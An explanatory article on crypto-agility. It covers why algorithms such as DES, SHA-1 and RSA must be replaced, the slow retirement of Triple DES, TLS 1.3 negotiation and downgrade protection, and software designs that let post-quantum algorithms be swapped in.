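# Crypto-agility and the replacement of broken algorithms

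## What is crypto-agility, and why do algorithms have to be replaced?

Crypto-agility is the ability to replace cryptographic algorithms without weakening security or disrupting operations. These algorithms are procedures for scrambling data, checking that nobody has altered it, and establishing who sent it. Bank cards, web browsers, phones, cars and satellites all depend on them, usually on several at once. Almost none of the algorithms in everyday use can be proven to stay secure. People trust them because experts have spent years trying to break them and failed. Now and then an expert succeeds, or computers become fast enough to break an algorithm by trial and error. Somebody then has to replace the algorithm in every product that contains it, which has sometimes taken decades.

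### Four building blocks

Cryptographers call their basic building blocks primitives, and four of them come up again and again.

A cipher scrambles data with a secret key, so that only someone with the same key can unscramble it. When a customer types a PIN at a cash machine, a cipher protects the PIN on its way to the bank.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length that serves as a fingerprint. Changing one letter of the input changes the whole fingerprint. Someone who downloads a program can check that the file arrived intact by computing its fingerprint and comparing it with the one on the publisher's website. This works only if nobody can find a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same fingerprint.

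A key exchange lets two parties who have never met agree on a secret key, even if someone is listening to their connection. A browser and a shop's website do this before the browser sends a card number, and then use the key with a cipher to encrypt the data they exchange.

A digital signature proves where a message came from. The signer produces it with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check it. For example, a phone checks the signature on a software update before installing it.

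Key exchange and digital signatures both use public-key cryptography, in which each party keeps one key private and publishes another that is mathematically related to it. The security depends on a mathematical problem that is easy in one direction and very hard in the other. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but recovering the primes from their product can be infeasible. RSA, a public-key algorithm named after its three inventors, relies on this difficulty. Ciphers and ordinary hash functions aren't built on a problem with such a neat mathematical structure, which helps them resist quantum computers.

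### How an algorithm loses its security

Cryptographers measure an algorithm's strength in bits. A strength of 80 bits means the best known attack takes about 2^80 steps, and each additional bit doubles the attacker's work. The number is only an estimate, and it can become invalid in three ways.

As computers get faster, a key that was once long enough can become too short. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US government's cipher from 1977, had a 56-bit key, which allows about 72 quadrillion possible keys. In 1997 thousands of computers working together found a DES key in 96 days by trying one key after another, according to Smid (2021), *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*. A year later the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, did it in 56 hours with one purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000. According to the EFF, the machine tried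 more than 88 billion keys a second, so it had tried roughly a quarter of the possible keys when it found the right one. In January 1999 the same machine and nearly 100,000 PCs cut the record to 22 hours and 15 minutes, according to the EFF's *Cracking DES*. None of these attacks needed a flaw in the design of DES, and a longer key prevents this kind of failure. At 88 billion keys a second, trying every 128-bit key would take about 10^20 years.

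Mathematicians also find shortcuts that can make an algorithm insecure even if its key or output is long enough to resist trial and error. The hash function SHA-1 has a 160-bit output, so finding a collision by trial and error should take about 2^80 attempts. In 2005 researchers found a quicker way, though SHA-1 stayed in use long afterwards. RSA has weakened more gradually. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the federal government's cryptographic standards, required RSA keys of at least 1,024 bits for signatures in 2000 and raised the minimum to 2,048 in 2013. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility*, a NIST white paper (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025), attributes the change to progress in factoring as well as faster computers. RSA users can choose a longer key, but SHA-1's output length is fixed, so its users need a different algorithm. Shortcuts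 can also be found with little warning. In December 2026 US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

The remaining threat is a large quantum computer, and none of the necessary size exists yet. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor described how such a computer could quickly factor big numbers and solve the related problem behind the usual key exchanges. Longer keys would delay this attack only a little. Schoinianakis, Hollebeek and Ounsworth (2024), in *Post-Quantum Cryptography for Engineers*, conclude that such a computer would make the traditional public-key algorithms obsolete, because their mathematical assumptions would no longer hold. Ciphers are much less vulnerable, because the best known general quantum attack roughly halves their strength in bits, and a 256-bit key would still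 be strong enough. Experts cited by Matishak and Martin think quantum computers are still years away from use outside research laboratories.

### Recorded traffic and forged signatures

Encryption that protects secrets needs to be replaced before anyone builds a quantum computer that can break it, because an attacker can record encrypted data now and decrypt it later. For signatures, there is generally no hurry until such a computer exists.

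An eavesdropper can record the key exchange between the browser and the shop, which crosses the network in the open, along with the encrypted data that follows. If he breaks the key exchange ten years later, he can work out the secret key that the two sides agreed on and decrypt everything they sent under it. The shop may have moved to a better algorithm by then, but that doesn't protect the old recording. *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2019) describes this risk for any algorithm that weakens with age, with or without quantum computers. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order issued that June, gives it as a reason for changing federal cryptography. The US National Security Agency (NSA) goes further and states that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information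 for this purpose, according to Matishak and Martin. The agency is well placed to know, but the press accounts of its warning give no cases.

By contrast, a browser checks the shop's signature at the moment of connection, so someone who learns to forge signatures in 2036 can impersonate the shop from then on, but not in connections made in 2026. If everyone has stopped accepting the old signature algorithm before forgery becomes possible, the forger gains nothing. Signatures that people rely on for a long time are an exception. A forger could backdate a thirty-year contract, or send false software to a satellite if nobody has been able to change the algorithm on board.

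The deadline for replacing a cipher or a key exchange therefore depends on how long the data must stay secret. Barker and Roginsky gave an example in 2019, when NIST expected a strength of 112 bits to be adequate until 2030. Data that had to stay secret for 15 years already needed more than 112 bits, because it would still need protection after 2030. The executive order's timetable also puts secrecy first. According to *The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, federal agencies must move their most important systems to post-quantum cryptography (algorithms meant to resist large quantum computers as well as ordinary ones) by the end of 2030 for establishing keys and by the end of 2031 for signatures.

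### Adding and retiring

Barker and colleagues define crypto-agility as the capabilities needed to replace and adapt algorithms "while preserving security and ongoing operations". The definition covers protocols (the rules machines use to communicate), applications, software, hardware, firmware and infrastructure. NIST issued an updated edition in June 2026, and the abstract by Barker, Chen and colleagues (2025) still gives the same definition.

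The white paper narrows that broad definition for three settings. In a computing system, agility means that applications can adopt new algorithms and stop using vulnerable ones without disrupting the running system. This may require new software libraries, and sometimes new hardware. In a protocol, two parties have to change together, so agility means that they can still communicate while new algorithms are introduced, and that the protocol prevents them from using the vulnerable ones. For an enterprise, agility means being able to move away from weak algorithms quickly without rebuilding the infrastructure or interrupting work more than necessary. A company can do well in one setting and badly in another. For example, its software may accept a new cipher after a small update, while a partner's system doesn't support it.

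All three versions include both adding new algorithms and retiring old ones. Shorter definitions tend to blur these two abilities. The definition from the European standards body ETSI, which Barker and colleagues quote in an appendix, mentions only a property that permits "changing or upgrading" algorithms. A product that keeps adding algorithms and never retires one could arguably meet that definition. A 2016 NIST presentation, in the same appendix, lists adding algorithms, gracefully retiring them, and selecting among the available ones in real time as separate abilities.

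Adding a new algorithm and removing an old one burden different people. A software maker can add an algorithm and leave the old one in place without breaking anyone's connection. Removing the old one cuts off every user who has nothing else, and the maker often cannot tell how many of those there are. Barker and colleagues call it relatively straightforward to specify how to use a better algorithm, although getting it into products can still take years. They are less optimistic about removal, because knowledge of who uses what is always imperfect, so nobody can be completely sure that it is safe. Yet much of the security comes from removal, because an attacker may be able to exploit a broken algorithm as long as a system still accepts it.

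### From DES to AES

The history of DES shows how long an algorithm can stay in use after people begin to doubt it. People questioned its key length from the start. A government workshop in 1977 concluded that 56 bits was acceptable but that 64 would have been better, and the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman kept objecting for years. DES still spread into banking and most American cryptographic products. NIST reviewed it about every five years. Smid, who was responsible for developing its successor at NIST, recalls that organisations with a large installed base tended to support keeping DES unless someone could clearly identify a major weakness. NIST kept it again in 1993 but gave notice that it would consider alternatives at the next review.

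Then NIST approved two replacements within about two years. The first, Triple DES, entered the standard in 1999 as a stopgap. It runs DES three times on each block of data, encrypting with one key, decrypting with a second and encrypting again. The decryption step lets a new device communicate with an old one, because if all the keys are the same, the first two steps cancel out and the result is ordinary DES. With three different keys, Triple DES has a strength of about 112 bits and takes about three times as much computing as DES. The lasting replacement was the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a new design with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. NIST chose it through an open international competition and published it in 2001, five years after the effort began.

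By the end of 2001, NIST had added AES, at least on paper, but had hardly begun to retire older algorithms. Jackson (2001), in *NIST goes public to keep federal secrets*, reported that AES would coexist with Triple DES for the foreseeable future and that products with either would stay approved for government use. NIST didn't withdraw DES itself until May 2005, almost seven years after the EFF's machine had shown that a small nonprofit could break it.

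Triple DES lasted much longer, and NIST phased it out gradually. In 2012 it capped the amount of data that users could encrypt under one set of three keys at 2^32 blocks, about 34 gigabytes. In 2017 it cut the cap to 2^20 blocks, about 8 megabytes. Two years later it declared Triple DES "deprecated" through 2023, meaning that people could use it if they accepted some risk, and "disallowed" afterwards, meaning that they could not use it to protect new data. NIST (2023) still allows Triple DES for decrypting data encrypted earlier, since otherwise old archives would become unreadable. After the end date, NIST was still proposing to remove Triple DES from another of its standards, one for checking that messages are authentic.

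Barker and colleagues say the move from Triple DES to AES took 23 years, from 2001 to 2024, though by exact dates it was closer to 22. By either count, retiring Triple DES took more than four times as long as developing AES.

Nobody had broken three-key Triple DES in the way the EFF broke DES, so its users had no urgent reason to switch, and the 23 years show how long a retirement can take without that pressure. The seven years for DES are more worrying because that break was public, cheap and complete. In 1999 NIST told agencies to build new systems with Triple DES, but it let them keep using DES in old ones.

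### Why the post-quantum transition is larger

When engineers moved from DES to AES, they replaced a cipher and could keep the key exchanges and signatures used with it. A large quantum computer would break both the usual key exchanges and the usual signatures, because they rely on closely related mathematical problems. Barker and colleagues therefore expect a much larger transition than any before it, in which engineers must replace all public-key algorithms instead of just one. The change affects the setup of nearly every secure connection and every device that checks a signature before installing software.

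NIST published the main replacements in 2024: ML-KEM, which lets two parties establish a shared key, and ML-DSA, which is used for digital signatures. Both rely on the difficulty of certain problems about structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

Engineers cannot always swap post-quantum algorithms directly for the old ones. *PQC for Engineers* (2024), a draft guide from the IETF, the body that standardises internet protocols, says this transition is unlike the one from DES to AES because some protocols will need to be redesigned. One reason is the size of the new signatures. An RSA signature with a 3,072-bit key takes up 384 bytes, while an ML-DSA signature of roughly the same strength against ordinary computers takes up 2,420 and may not fit in a protocol designed for RSA.

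## How can two parties to a protocol change the algorithm they use?

A browser maker can add ML-KEM in a software update, but the browser will still have to connect to servers that don't support it. The two machines need to find out which algorithms they share and agree on one, a process called negotiation. This lets people upgrade millions of machines without a common switching date, but both sides have to be online at the same time. Someone who encrypts an email or signs a file can't negotiate with the reader's software, so changing algorithms is harder in those cases.

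### Designing for replacement

*Guidelines for Cryptographic Algorithm Agility and Selecting Mandatory-to-Implement Algorithms* (Housley, 2015), which engineers usually cite as RFC 7696, sets out the IETF's advice on the subject. Housley tells protocol designers to assume that every algorithm will eventually become obsolete, and admits that earlier attempts at agility had not fully succeeded.

A protocol needs at least an algorithm identifier, a standard code in a message, file or certificate that identifies the algorithm the sender used or is offering. Without one, the recipient has to infer the algorithm from the protocol's version number, so each new algorithm requires a new version of the protocol. Barker and colleagues write that producing a new version usually takes a standards body significant effort. With identifiers, the standards body can describe the new algorithm in a short separate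 document and assign it an unused code.

Everyone has to read a code the same way, so Housley recommends a public registry. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) keeps the registries for internet protocols. Once a code is in a registry, nobody should change or remove it, because a device sold ten years ago may still be sending it with its original meaning. If the algorithm turns out to be weak, IANA can mark the code as deprecated instead.

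Before NIST finished ML-KEM, for example, engineers tested a draft called Kyber, and one of the combinations they tested had the code 25497. The final algorithm was not compatible with the draft, so it needed new codes. *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* (Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues) defined them in August 2026. IANA kept the Kyber entry and marked it as discouraged.

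Identifiers don't help two machines that have no algorithm in common. Housley therefore wants every protocol to have at least one strong mandatory-to-implement algorithm, which every product must include. Users can still prefer another. The mandatory set should be small, and the IETF should change it before any algorithm in it becomes weak enough to break. Housley recommends listing these algorithms in a companion document, so that engineers can revise the list without changing the protocol specification.

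Product makers also need to know how algorithm requirements are likely to change. IETF specifications use MUST for a requirement, SHOULD for a strong recommendation and MAY for an option. Housley describes adding a plus or minus sign to these words to forecast changes. An algorithm marked SHOULD+ will probably become a MUST, one marked SHOULD- will probably drop to a MAY or lower, and one marked MUST- is required now but likely to be downgraded. A company designing a product meant to last ten years can then include the SHOULD+ algorithm from the start.

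S/MIME, a standard for encrypted and signed email, introduced support for AES in 2004 and made it mandatory in 2010, so makers of email programs had six years to add it. A change this gradual is possible only when an algorithm weakens slowly. Housley wrote in 2015 that failures without warning were rare, but the discoveries that AI companies disclosed in December 2026 make that less safe to assume.

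### A TLS 1.3 handshake, step by step

The Transport Layer Security (TLS) protocol protects connections to web addresses beginning with "https". Version 1.3 dates from 2018, and its current specification is *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026). Every connection opens with a handshake, in which the two machines choose algorithms, establish keys and check the server's identity.

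Suppose a browser supports two key exchanges. The first, X25519, is a traditional elliptic-curve exchange that a large quantum computer would break. The second, X25519MLKEM768, is a hybrid that runs X25519 and a version of ML-KEM together, so the result stays secure as long as either one remains unbroken.

The browser begins by sending a message called the ClientHello. It contains 32 random bytes and lists of the TLS versions, ciphers and key exchanges the browser supports and the signature algorithms it can check. Each entry in these lists is a two-byte code. To save time, the browser also includes its half of a key exchange, called a key share, for one or more of the options. The X25519 share is a 32-byte public value. The hybrid share is 1,216 bytes because it adds a 1,184-byte ML-KEM public key.

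The server compares these lists with its own. Rescorla requires it to skip any cipher code it doesn't recognise, so a new browser can offer a new cipher to an old server without breaking the connection. The server then picks a cipher, a key exchange and a signature algorithm. Its reply, the ServerHello, contains the codes for the cipher and the key exchange, along with the server's own key share. If the server has chosen the hybrid, that share is 1,120 bytes long, made up of 32 bytes for X25519 and 1,088 bytes containing a fresh secret that only the holder of the browser's ML-KEM private key can recover.

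Both machines can now calculate the same keys. With X25519, each one combines its own private value with the other's public value to get the same 32-byte secret. With ML-KEM, the browser decrypts the 32-byte secret that the server sent. Both machines use these two secrets, together with a hash of the messages so far, to derive the keys that encrypt everything after the ServerHello. An eavesdropper has seen both key shares but neither private value.

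Next the server proves its identity. It sends a certificate, a signed statement from a certification authority that a certain public key belongs to the shop. Then it uses the matching private key to sign a hash of the handshake so far. Finally it sends a "Finished" message, a check value computed from the handshake and the new keys. The browser verifies the certificate, the signature and the check value, and returns its own "Finished" message. It normally sends the card number only after these steps.

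| | X25519 | X25519MLKEM768 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier code | 29 (0x001D) | 4588 (0x11EC) |
| Browser's key share | 32 bytes | 1,216 bytes |
| Server's key share | 32 bytes | 1,120 bytes |
| Secret that both sides compute | 32 bytes | 64 bytes |

The two shares together grow from 64 bytes to 2,336. This is still small compared with a typical web page, but it can make the ClientHello too large for one network packet, which some equipment handles badly.

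Sometimes the browser sends no share for the key exchange that the server selects. If that key exchange is on the browser's list, the server requests the missing share, and the browser sends a second ClientHello. This adds a round trip. A browser could avoid it by sending a share for everything on its list. Sending an X25519 share alongside the hybrid one adds only 32 bytes, but a second post-quantum share could add more than a thousand.

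If the two lists have nothing in common, the server must end the connection. To prevent this, standards make some algorithms mandatory to implement. Unless the standard for a particular application specifies otherwise, TLS 1.3 products must support, among other algorithms, AES with a 128-bit key and a traditional key exchange on the elliptic curve P-256. A large quantum computer would break that key exchange, which is the fallback that all TLS 1.3 products normally share.

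### Why the two sides must authenticate the negotiation

The ClientHello crosses the network before the two machines share any keys, so someone who controls a router between them can read and change it. He could delete the hybrid's code and key share and pass on the rest. The browser would then appear to support only X25519, so the server would pick that. If nothing else protected the handshake, the connection would work normally and neither side would notice. The attacker could record the traffic and decrypt it once he had a quantum computer. This is a downgrade attack, and it would make adding a better algorithm pointless against anyone who could change the ClientHello.

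TLS 1.3 prevents this by having both machines hash the handshake messages, joined end to end in order:

H = Hash(M₁ ‖ M₂ ‖ … ‖ Mₙ)

Here M₁ is the ClientHello. The browser computes the hash from the message it sent, and the server computes it from the message it received. If the attacker has deleted even one code, the two hashes differ. The server signs its hash, so the signature doesn't match the browser's hash, and the browser ends the connection. The keys also depend on the hash, so in practice the browser detects the change even sooner, when it can't decrypt the server's reply.

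To get around this, the attacker has to forge the server's signature while the browser is waiting. A traditional signature can therefore protect the choice of a post-quantum key exchange until large quantum computers exist.

The signature algorithm will eventually need replacing too. Housley warns that if a protocol allows only one algorithm for authenticating the negotiation, that algorithm will eventually prove weak, and an attacker may then be able to influence every other choice. Barker and colleagues say this algorithm should be at least as strong as any cipher suite the two sides may later negotiate. In TLS 1.3, the browser's list includes the signature algorithm, so browser makers can replace it. But as long as a browser accepts a broken signature algorithm, an attacker can pose as the server and choose it.

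Authentication also can't make up for a weak algorithm. Two machines may settle on X25519 without interference, perhaps because one of them supports nothing better. Westerbaan and Usama Sardar (2026), in *Updated recommendations for TLS keyshares*, point out that once large quantum computers exist, an attacker could exploit such a connection even if the server has a post-quantum certificate. The attacker would let the genuine signature through, work out the keys from the X25519 shares, and then read or alter what the two sides send. To prevent this, at least one side has to refuse X25519 altogether.

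Downgrades to older versions of TLS need a separate defence. An attacker might delete version 1.3 from the browser's list so that the server falls back to version 1.2 and its weaker options. Rescorla requires a server that supports version 1.3, but is negotiating 1.2, to put a fixed pattern in the last eight bytes of its random value. The first seven bytes spell "DOWNGRD" in ASCII. A browser that offered version 1.3 ends the connection if it receives this pattern, because the pattern shows that the server also supports 1.3 and should have chosen it. The attacker can't erase the pattern unnoticed if the server's TLS 1.2 signature covers the random values, but the defence fails in one old form of key exchange based on RSA, where no signature covers them.

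These checks cover only the messages the two machines exchange, and an attacker might influence the browser before it sends anything. The IETF draft *TLS Key Share Prediction* (2026) describes a way to avoid wrong guesses about key shares. The server's operator publishes its preferred key exchanges in the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory in which browsers look up addresses. Many DNS answers are unauthenticated, so an attacker could forge one that favours X25519. The browser would then send only an X25519 share, and a server that wanted to save a round trip might accept it. The TLS checks would pass, because the server received exactly what the browser sent. A server can prevent this by choosing from the browser's full list and asking for another share if necessary.

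### Whole suites or separate parts

In TLS 1.2, a single code identified a cipher suite, a named set of algorithms that the two sides chose as a unit. For example, TLS_ECDHE_RSA_WITH_AES_128_GCM_SHA256 means an elliptic-curve key exchange, an RSA signature, AES with a 128-bit key in GCM mode, and the hash function SHA-256. The two sides chose the curve from a separate list. Designers could check that each suite as a whole was complete and that its parts worked together.

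The drawback is that the number of suites multiplies. With four types of key exchange, three signature algorithms and five ciphers, a designer who wants every combination needs 60 suites, and a fifth type of key exchange adds 15 more. If each algorithm has its own code instead, the designer needs 12 codes, plus one for the new key exchange.

The TLS 1.2 specification listed 37 cipher suites, and later additions brought the registry for TLS 1.2 and earlier versions to more than 300. The original specification of TLS 1.3 defined five. In TLS 1.3, a cipher suite names only a cipher and a hash function, and the browser lists key exchanges and signature algorithms separately. Separate lists account for only part of the reduction, because the designers of TLS 1.3 also dropped every cipher they considered outdated.

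Separate lists have drawbacks too. The software has to work out during the handshake which combinations are acceptable, and a combination is only as strong as its weakest part. In Housley's example, the sender encrypts a message with a 128-bit AES key and then encrypts that key with a 256-bit key, but the message still has at most 128 bits of protection. Housley considers both designs acceptable and mainly asks protocol designers to pick one and use it consistently.

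An identifier can also specify too little. Some TLS 1.2 suites named a key exchange without fixing the length of its public key. Operators could move to longer keys without waiting for a new identifier, but some machines couldn't connect because they expected different lengths. Housley concludes that the two sides must negotiate anything the identifier doesn't specify. TLS 1.3 avoids this problem because each key exchange identifier also fixes the key length.

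Separate lists have worked well for the post-quantum transition. Engineers added X25519MLKEM768 to TLS 1.3 with one new code and a separate document, without changing the protocol's version number, though Rescorla revised some wording that had assumed traditional key exchanges. The browser offers the hybrid in a list still called "supported groups", after the mathematical groups behind those exchanges, although the name no longer fits everything on it.

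Recommending the hybrid took agreement, but it didn't take a new TLS specification either, because IANA's registry has a column for recommended algorithms. The IESG, the committee that approves IETF standards, reported that the main controversy was which of three new hybrids to recommend. In the final standard, Kwiatkowski and colleagues recommend only X25519MLKEM768, which was already in wide use.

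Servers that support only TLS 1.2 can't use any of these hybrids, because the standard defines them for version 1.3. Their operators have to upgrade the protocol before they can change the key exchange. To keep this problem from growing, *New Protocols Using TLS Must Require TLS 1.3* (Salz and Aviram, 2026) requires designers of new protocols that use TLS to start with version 1.3.

### Email, signed files and certificates

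When someone sends an encrypted email, the recipient's computer may be switched off, so the sender's program has to choose a cipher without checking which ones the recipient's program supports. If it chooses an unsupported one, the recipient can't read the message.

S/MIME partly solves this by letting email programs list the algorithms they support, in order of preference, in the messages they send. After receiving one message from a colleague, a program can choose an algorithm for the reply that the colleague's software supports. But a message to several people needs a cipher that all of them support. If 70% of people had a new cipher, ten randomly chosen recipients would all have it only about 3% of the time. A program sending a first message to a stranger may have no list, and its safest guess is a mandatory-to-implement algorithm. The reader's software must also keep the old algorithm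 to open stored messages, such as archives encrypted with Triple DES.

A company that publishes a program knows even less about which algorithms the other side supports, because it may never hear from the people who download it. It can attach two signatures to the file, one made with the old algorithm and one with the new, and let each computer check the one it supports. Together, an RSA signature and an ML-DSA signature of the sizes given earlier would add 2,804 bytes, which hardly matters for most programs.

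The second signature improves security only when computers require it. Suppose an attacker can forge the old signature. He can alter the program, sign it with the old algorithm and leave out the new signature. A computer that accepts either signature will install the altered program, even if it is able to check the new one. This resembles deleting the strong option from a ClientHello, but there is no live handshake in which the computer could discover the deletion. The computer therefore needs a rule, set in advance, that files from this publisher must carry the new signature.

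Some systems need a signature that everybody can check. For example, network operators use the Resource Public Key Infrastructure to verify who holds which internet addresses. All its software must support the same signature algorithm so that operators everywhere can verify the signatures. The transition plan has operators introduce a second algorithm well before they phase out the first.

Two parties can only partly negotiate a change of certificate algorithm. A browser can tell a server which signature algorithms it accepts in certificates, and a server that has two certificates can send the suitable one. But the browser must also trace that certificate back to a trust anchor, a public key that it already trusts. The server can't supply a new trust anchor during the handshake, so somebody has to install it on the device beforehand.

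Certification authorities often expect their own certificates to last for decades. Housley explains that this makes an old algorithm hard to retire. If a browser maker drops the signature algorithm that a long-lived certificate uses, every certificate issued under that certificate becomes invalid, so all the affected websites would need new certificates before the change.

Barker and colleagues compare two ways of introducing post-quantum certificates. An authority can put a traditional key and a post-quantum key in one certificate, and devices always use both. This requires a new trust anchor, which takes a lot of work to distribute, and perhaps another one later if people want to drop the traditional key. The authority can instead run two separate hierarchies, each with its own trust anchor. Devices have more to check on each connection, but the old hierarchy is easier to retire because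 the authority can stop issuing certificates in it.

### Adding and removing an algorithm for 1,000 clients

A server might have 1,000 clients, such as browsers, phones or payment terminals. All of them support an old key exchange, and 700 also support a new one. The operator can choose among three settings.

| Server accepts | Clients using the new algorithm | Clients using the old algorithm | Clients unable to connect |
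|---|---|---|---|
| Old only | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Both, preferring the new | 700 | 300 | 0 |
| New only | 700 | 0 | 300 |

When the operator adds the new algorithm, 700 clients start using it at their next connection, and their owners don't have to do anything. The other 300 keep using the old algorithm. Nobody loses service, but the traffic of those 300 is no better protected than before.

When the operator removes the old algorithm, the 300 clients stop sending data under it only because they can no longer connect to the server. The other 700 gain less than one might expect, since they were already using the new algorithm and the authenticated handshake kept attackers from forcing them back to the old one. Whether to remove it depends on how weak it is and what the 300 clients are for. If anyone can break it with a downloaded script, cutting them off may be the safer choice. If the clients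 are payment terminals and the weakness is still theoretical, the operator will probably want to upgrade them first.

The operator has to measure how many clients support the new algorithm. The lists in the ClientHello messages show that 700 of the 1,000 clients are ready before the operator changes anything. Recording which algorithm the server picks isn't enough at the start, because until the new algorithm is available, that record only shows all 1,000 clients using the old one.

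Counting connections instead of clients can also mislead. Suppose each of the 700 newer clients connects ten times a day, while each of the 300 older ones connects once every 30 days. On an average day the server handles 7,000 connections from the newer clients and ten from the older ones. More than 99.8% of the logged connections could use the new algorithm, yet removing the old one would cut off 30% of the clients. The operator has to count separate clients for at least a month to see all 1,000, and could still miss a device that connects once a year.

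Housley recommends that software include a way to measure the shift from one algorithm to another. Operators eventually have to pick a date for the switch, even if they don't have a complete count of who has moved. They can all switch on the same day, or each can choose its own date.

An old signature algorithm remains a danger until clients stop accepting it, because a forger posing as the server isn't bound by the real server's settings. Before a browser maker drops support for the algorithm, it needs to know how many of the servers its users visit still depend on it, and it can't get that from any single server's log.

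## How is software built so that an algorithm can be swapped?

Two machines can agree on a new algorithm only if the software on both can run it. If programmers have written RSA directly into a program in fifty places, somebody has to find and change all fifty, perhaps with a scanning tool. If the program calls a separate library for cryptography, updating the library or changing one line in a settings file may be enough. But even a well-organised program can have problems with data it stored years ago, and some chips can't be changed at all.

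### Interfaces, providers and policies

Barker and colleagues describe three layers. An application, such as an email program, calls a cryptographic interface, a set of commands like "encrypt this" or "check this signature". A provider, usually a software library, carries out the command. The system's administrator sets a policy that specifies which algorithms the provider may use and for what.

The policy can treat encryption and decryption differently. In one example, a library still contains Triple DES. The policy blocks all encryption with it but allows decryption, so people can still open old files and emails.

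Java, a programming language common in banks and large companies, has had providers since the late 1990s. When a program requests a "SHA256withRSA" signature, Java goes through its list of installed providers until it finds one that offers it. A bank can switch to a faster or better-tested version of RSA by changing the list. Switching to ML-DSA is harder because the program's request names RSA. Somebody has to edit that request, unless the program reads the algorithm's name from a settings file.

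Sometimes the interface has to change too. Java's command for key exchange expected each side to contribute a public value, as with X25519, so ML-KEM didn't fit it. Java's developers added a new command in 2023 and ML-KEM in 2025. A program that still calls the old command can't get ML-KEM just by installing a new provider.

OpenSSL, a library that many web servers use, adopted providers in 2021 with version 3.0. Its default provider contains the algorithms in common use. Outdated ones, such as single DES, are in a separate "legacy" provider, and programs can use them only if someone loads that provider. Outsiders can also write providers. The Open Quantum Safe project wrote one that let people test post-quantum algorithms in OpenSSL well before version 3.5 included ML-KEM and ML-DSA in April 2025.

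On Fedora and Red Hat Enterprise Linux, an administrator can set the cryptographic policy for a whole machine with one command. The command selects a level such as LEGACY, DEFAULT or FUTURE and writes matching settings for OpenSSL, Java, remote login and several other components. In 2022 the default policy of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 stopped accepting SHA-1 signatures, but administrators who still needed them could allow them again with another command. The policy doesn't apply to every program, because some override the settings and others contain their own cryptographic code.

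TeleTrusT, the German IT security association, asks manufacturers in its guide *Kryptoagilität* (2026) to build products this way, with cryptographic functions in modules that they can replace under controlled conditions. It also asks for secure default settings, an update plan, and tests. The layers add risk, because every additional option is more code that can contain mistakes. Barker and colleagues warn about this, and some designers avoid it by deliberately committing to a single algorithm.

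### Asking for a purpose instead of an algorithm

Suppose a company signs contracts and keeps them in an archive. A programmer might write this:

```
# Signing
signature = rsa_sign(private_key, contract)
archive.save(contract, signature)      # field holds exactly 384 bytes

# Checking
valid = rsa_verify(public_key, contract, signature)
```

To move to ML-DSA, somebody has to edit both calls, widen the field in the archive and find a way to tell old signatures from new ones. A more agile version asks for a signature that suits a purpose, and saves an algorithm identifier with the result:

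```
# Signing
result = sign(contract, purpose = "contracts")
archive.save(contract, result.algorithm_id, result.key_id,
             result.signature)         # field holds any length

# Checking
record = archive.load(contract)
if policy.forbids(record.algorithm_id, "check contracts"):
    reject
valid = verify(contract, record)
```

The administrator sets the algorithm for the company's contracts in a single policy. Contracts from before and after a change can sit in the same archive because each record has a label naming its algorithm. The program has to confirm that the policy allows that algorithm before it checks the signature. Otherwise, someone with access to the archive could forge a signature with a broken algorithm and put that algorithm on the label. The program should also confirm that the key belongs to the algorithm on the label.

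Tink, an open-source library from Google, works in a similar way. The programmer specifies a purpose, such as encryption that also detects tampering, and gives Tink a keyset, which is a collection of keys for that purpose that may use different algorithms. Tink uses one of them, the primary key, for all new data. By default, it puts five bytes in front of each encrypted message, one for the format and four to identify the key. When Tink decrypts the message, it reads these bytes to pick the right key.

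A company with 100 servers can use a keyset to change its cipher without an interruption. It first adds a key for the new cipher to the keyset on every server but leaves the old key as the primary one. All the servers can then read data in the new format, but none writes any. The company then makes the new key primary, one server at a time. When no data encrypted with the old key remains, it can disable that key. If the company had made the new key primary straight away, the first servers to change would have written data that the others couldn't read.

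### Sizes, errors and stored data

A common interface works best when the old and new algorithms take similar inputs and produce similar outputs. Barker and colleagues give the example of CCM and GCM, two ways of using AES that both encrypt data and detect changes to it. With well-chosen default settings, a program can call either one in almost the same way.

Replacing RSA with ML-DSA is harder to do without affecting other parts of the software, because the larger signature doesn't fit the 384-byte field in the first version of the archive. A database might refuse to save the signature, or might cut off the end without anyone noticing until verification failed. Barker and colleagues advise designers not to assume any particular size for keys and other cryptographic data in memory, storage or the interface.

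Algorithms can also handle corrupted input differently. Many libraries return an error when an RSA-encrypted message arrives damaged. Attackers have used such errors to work out secrets, so ML-KEM's decryption step is designed to return a wrong secret of the normal length if the message has been altered. The two sides discover the problem later, when their keys don't match. A programmer who switches to ML-KEM therefore can't rely on a decryption error to detect an altered message.

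Changing a setting doesn't re-encrypt a company's existing files, so they need a separate plan. *Planning a Post-Quantum Migration for Enterprise Java* (Eisele, 2026) gives an example in which an employee adds a dependent in a benefits portal and a program sends the record to an insurer in an encrypted file. The record may have to stay secret for ten years. AES encrypts the file, and RSA encrypts the AES key. A large quantum computer would break only RSA, so Eisele recommends keeping AES and changing how the insurer receives the key.

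The same structure also reduces the work of converting old archives. A million files of 10 megabytes each contain 10 terabytes of data. If the owner only has to re-encrypt the AES keys with ML-KEM, the new key material comes to about 1.1 gigabytes. If AES itself were broken, the owner would have to decrypt and re-encrypt all 10 terabytes. Neither measure protects copies that an attacker has already made or old backups that nobody converts.

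Someone at the insurer also has to change the program that opens the file. Eisele points out that upgrading the portal's web gateway protects the employee's connection but not the file, and wouldn't count the change as finished until the insurer's program had opened a file in the new format. Similarly, a signer can't switch to a new signature algorithm until every program that checks the signatures can handle it.

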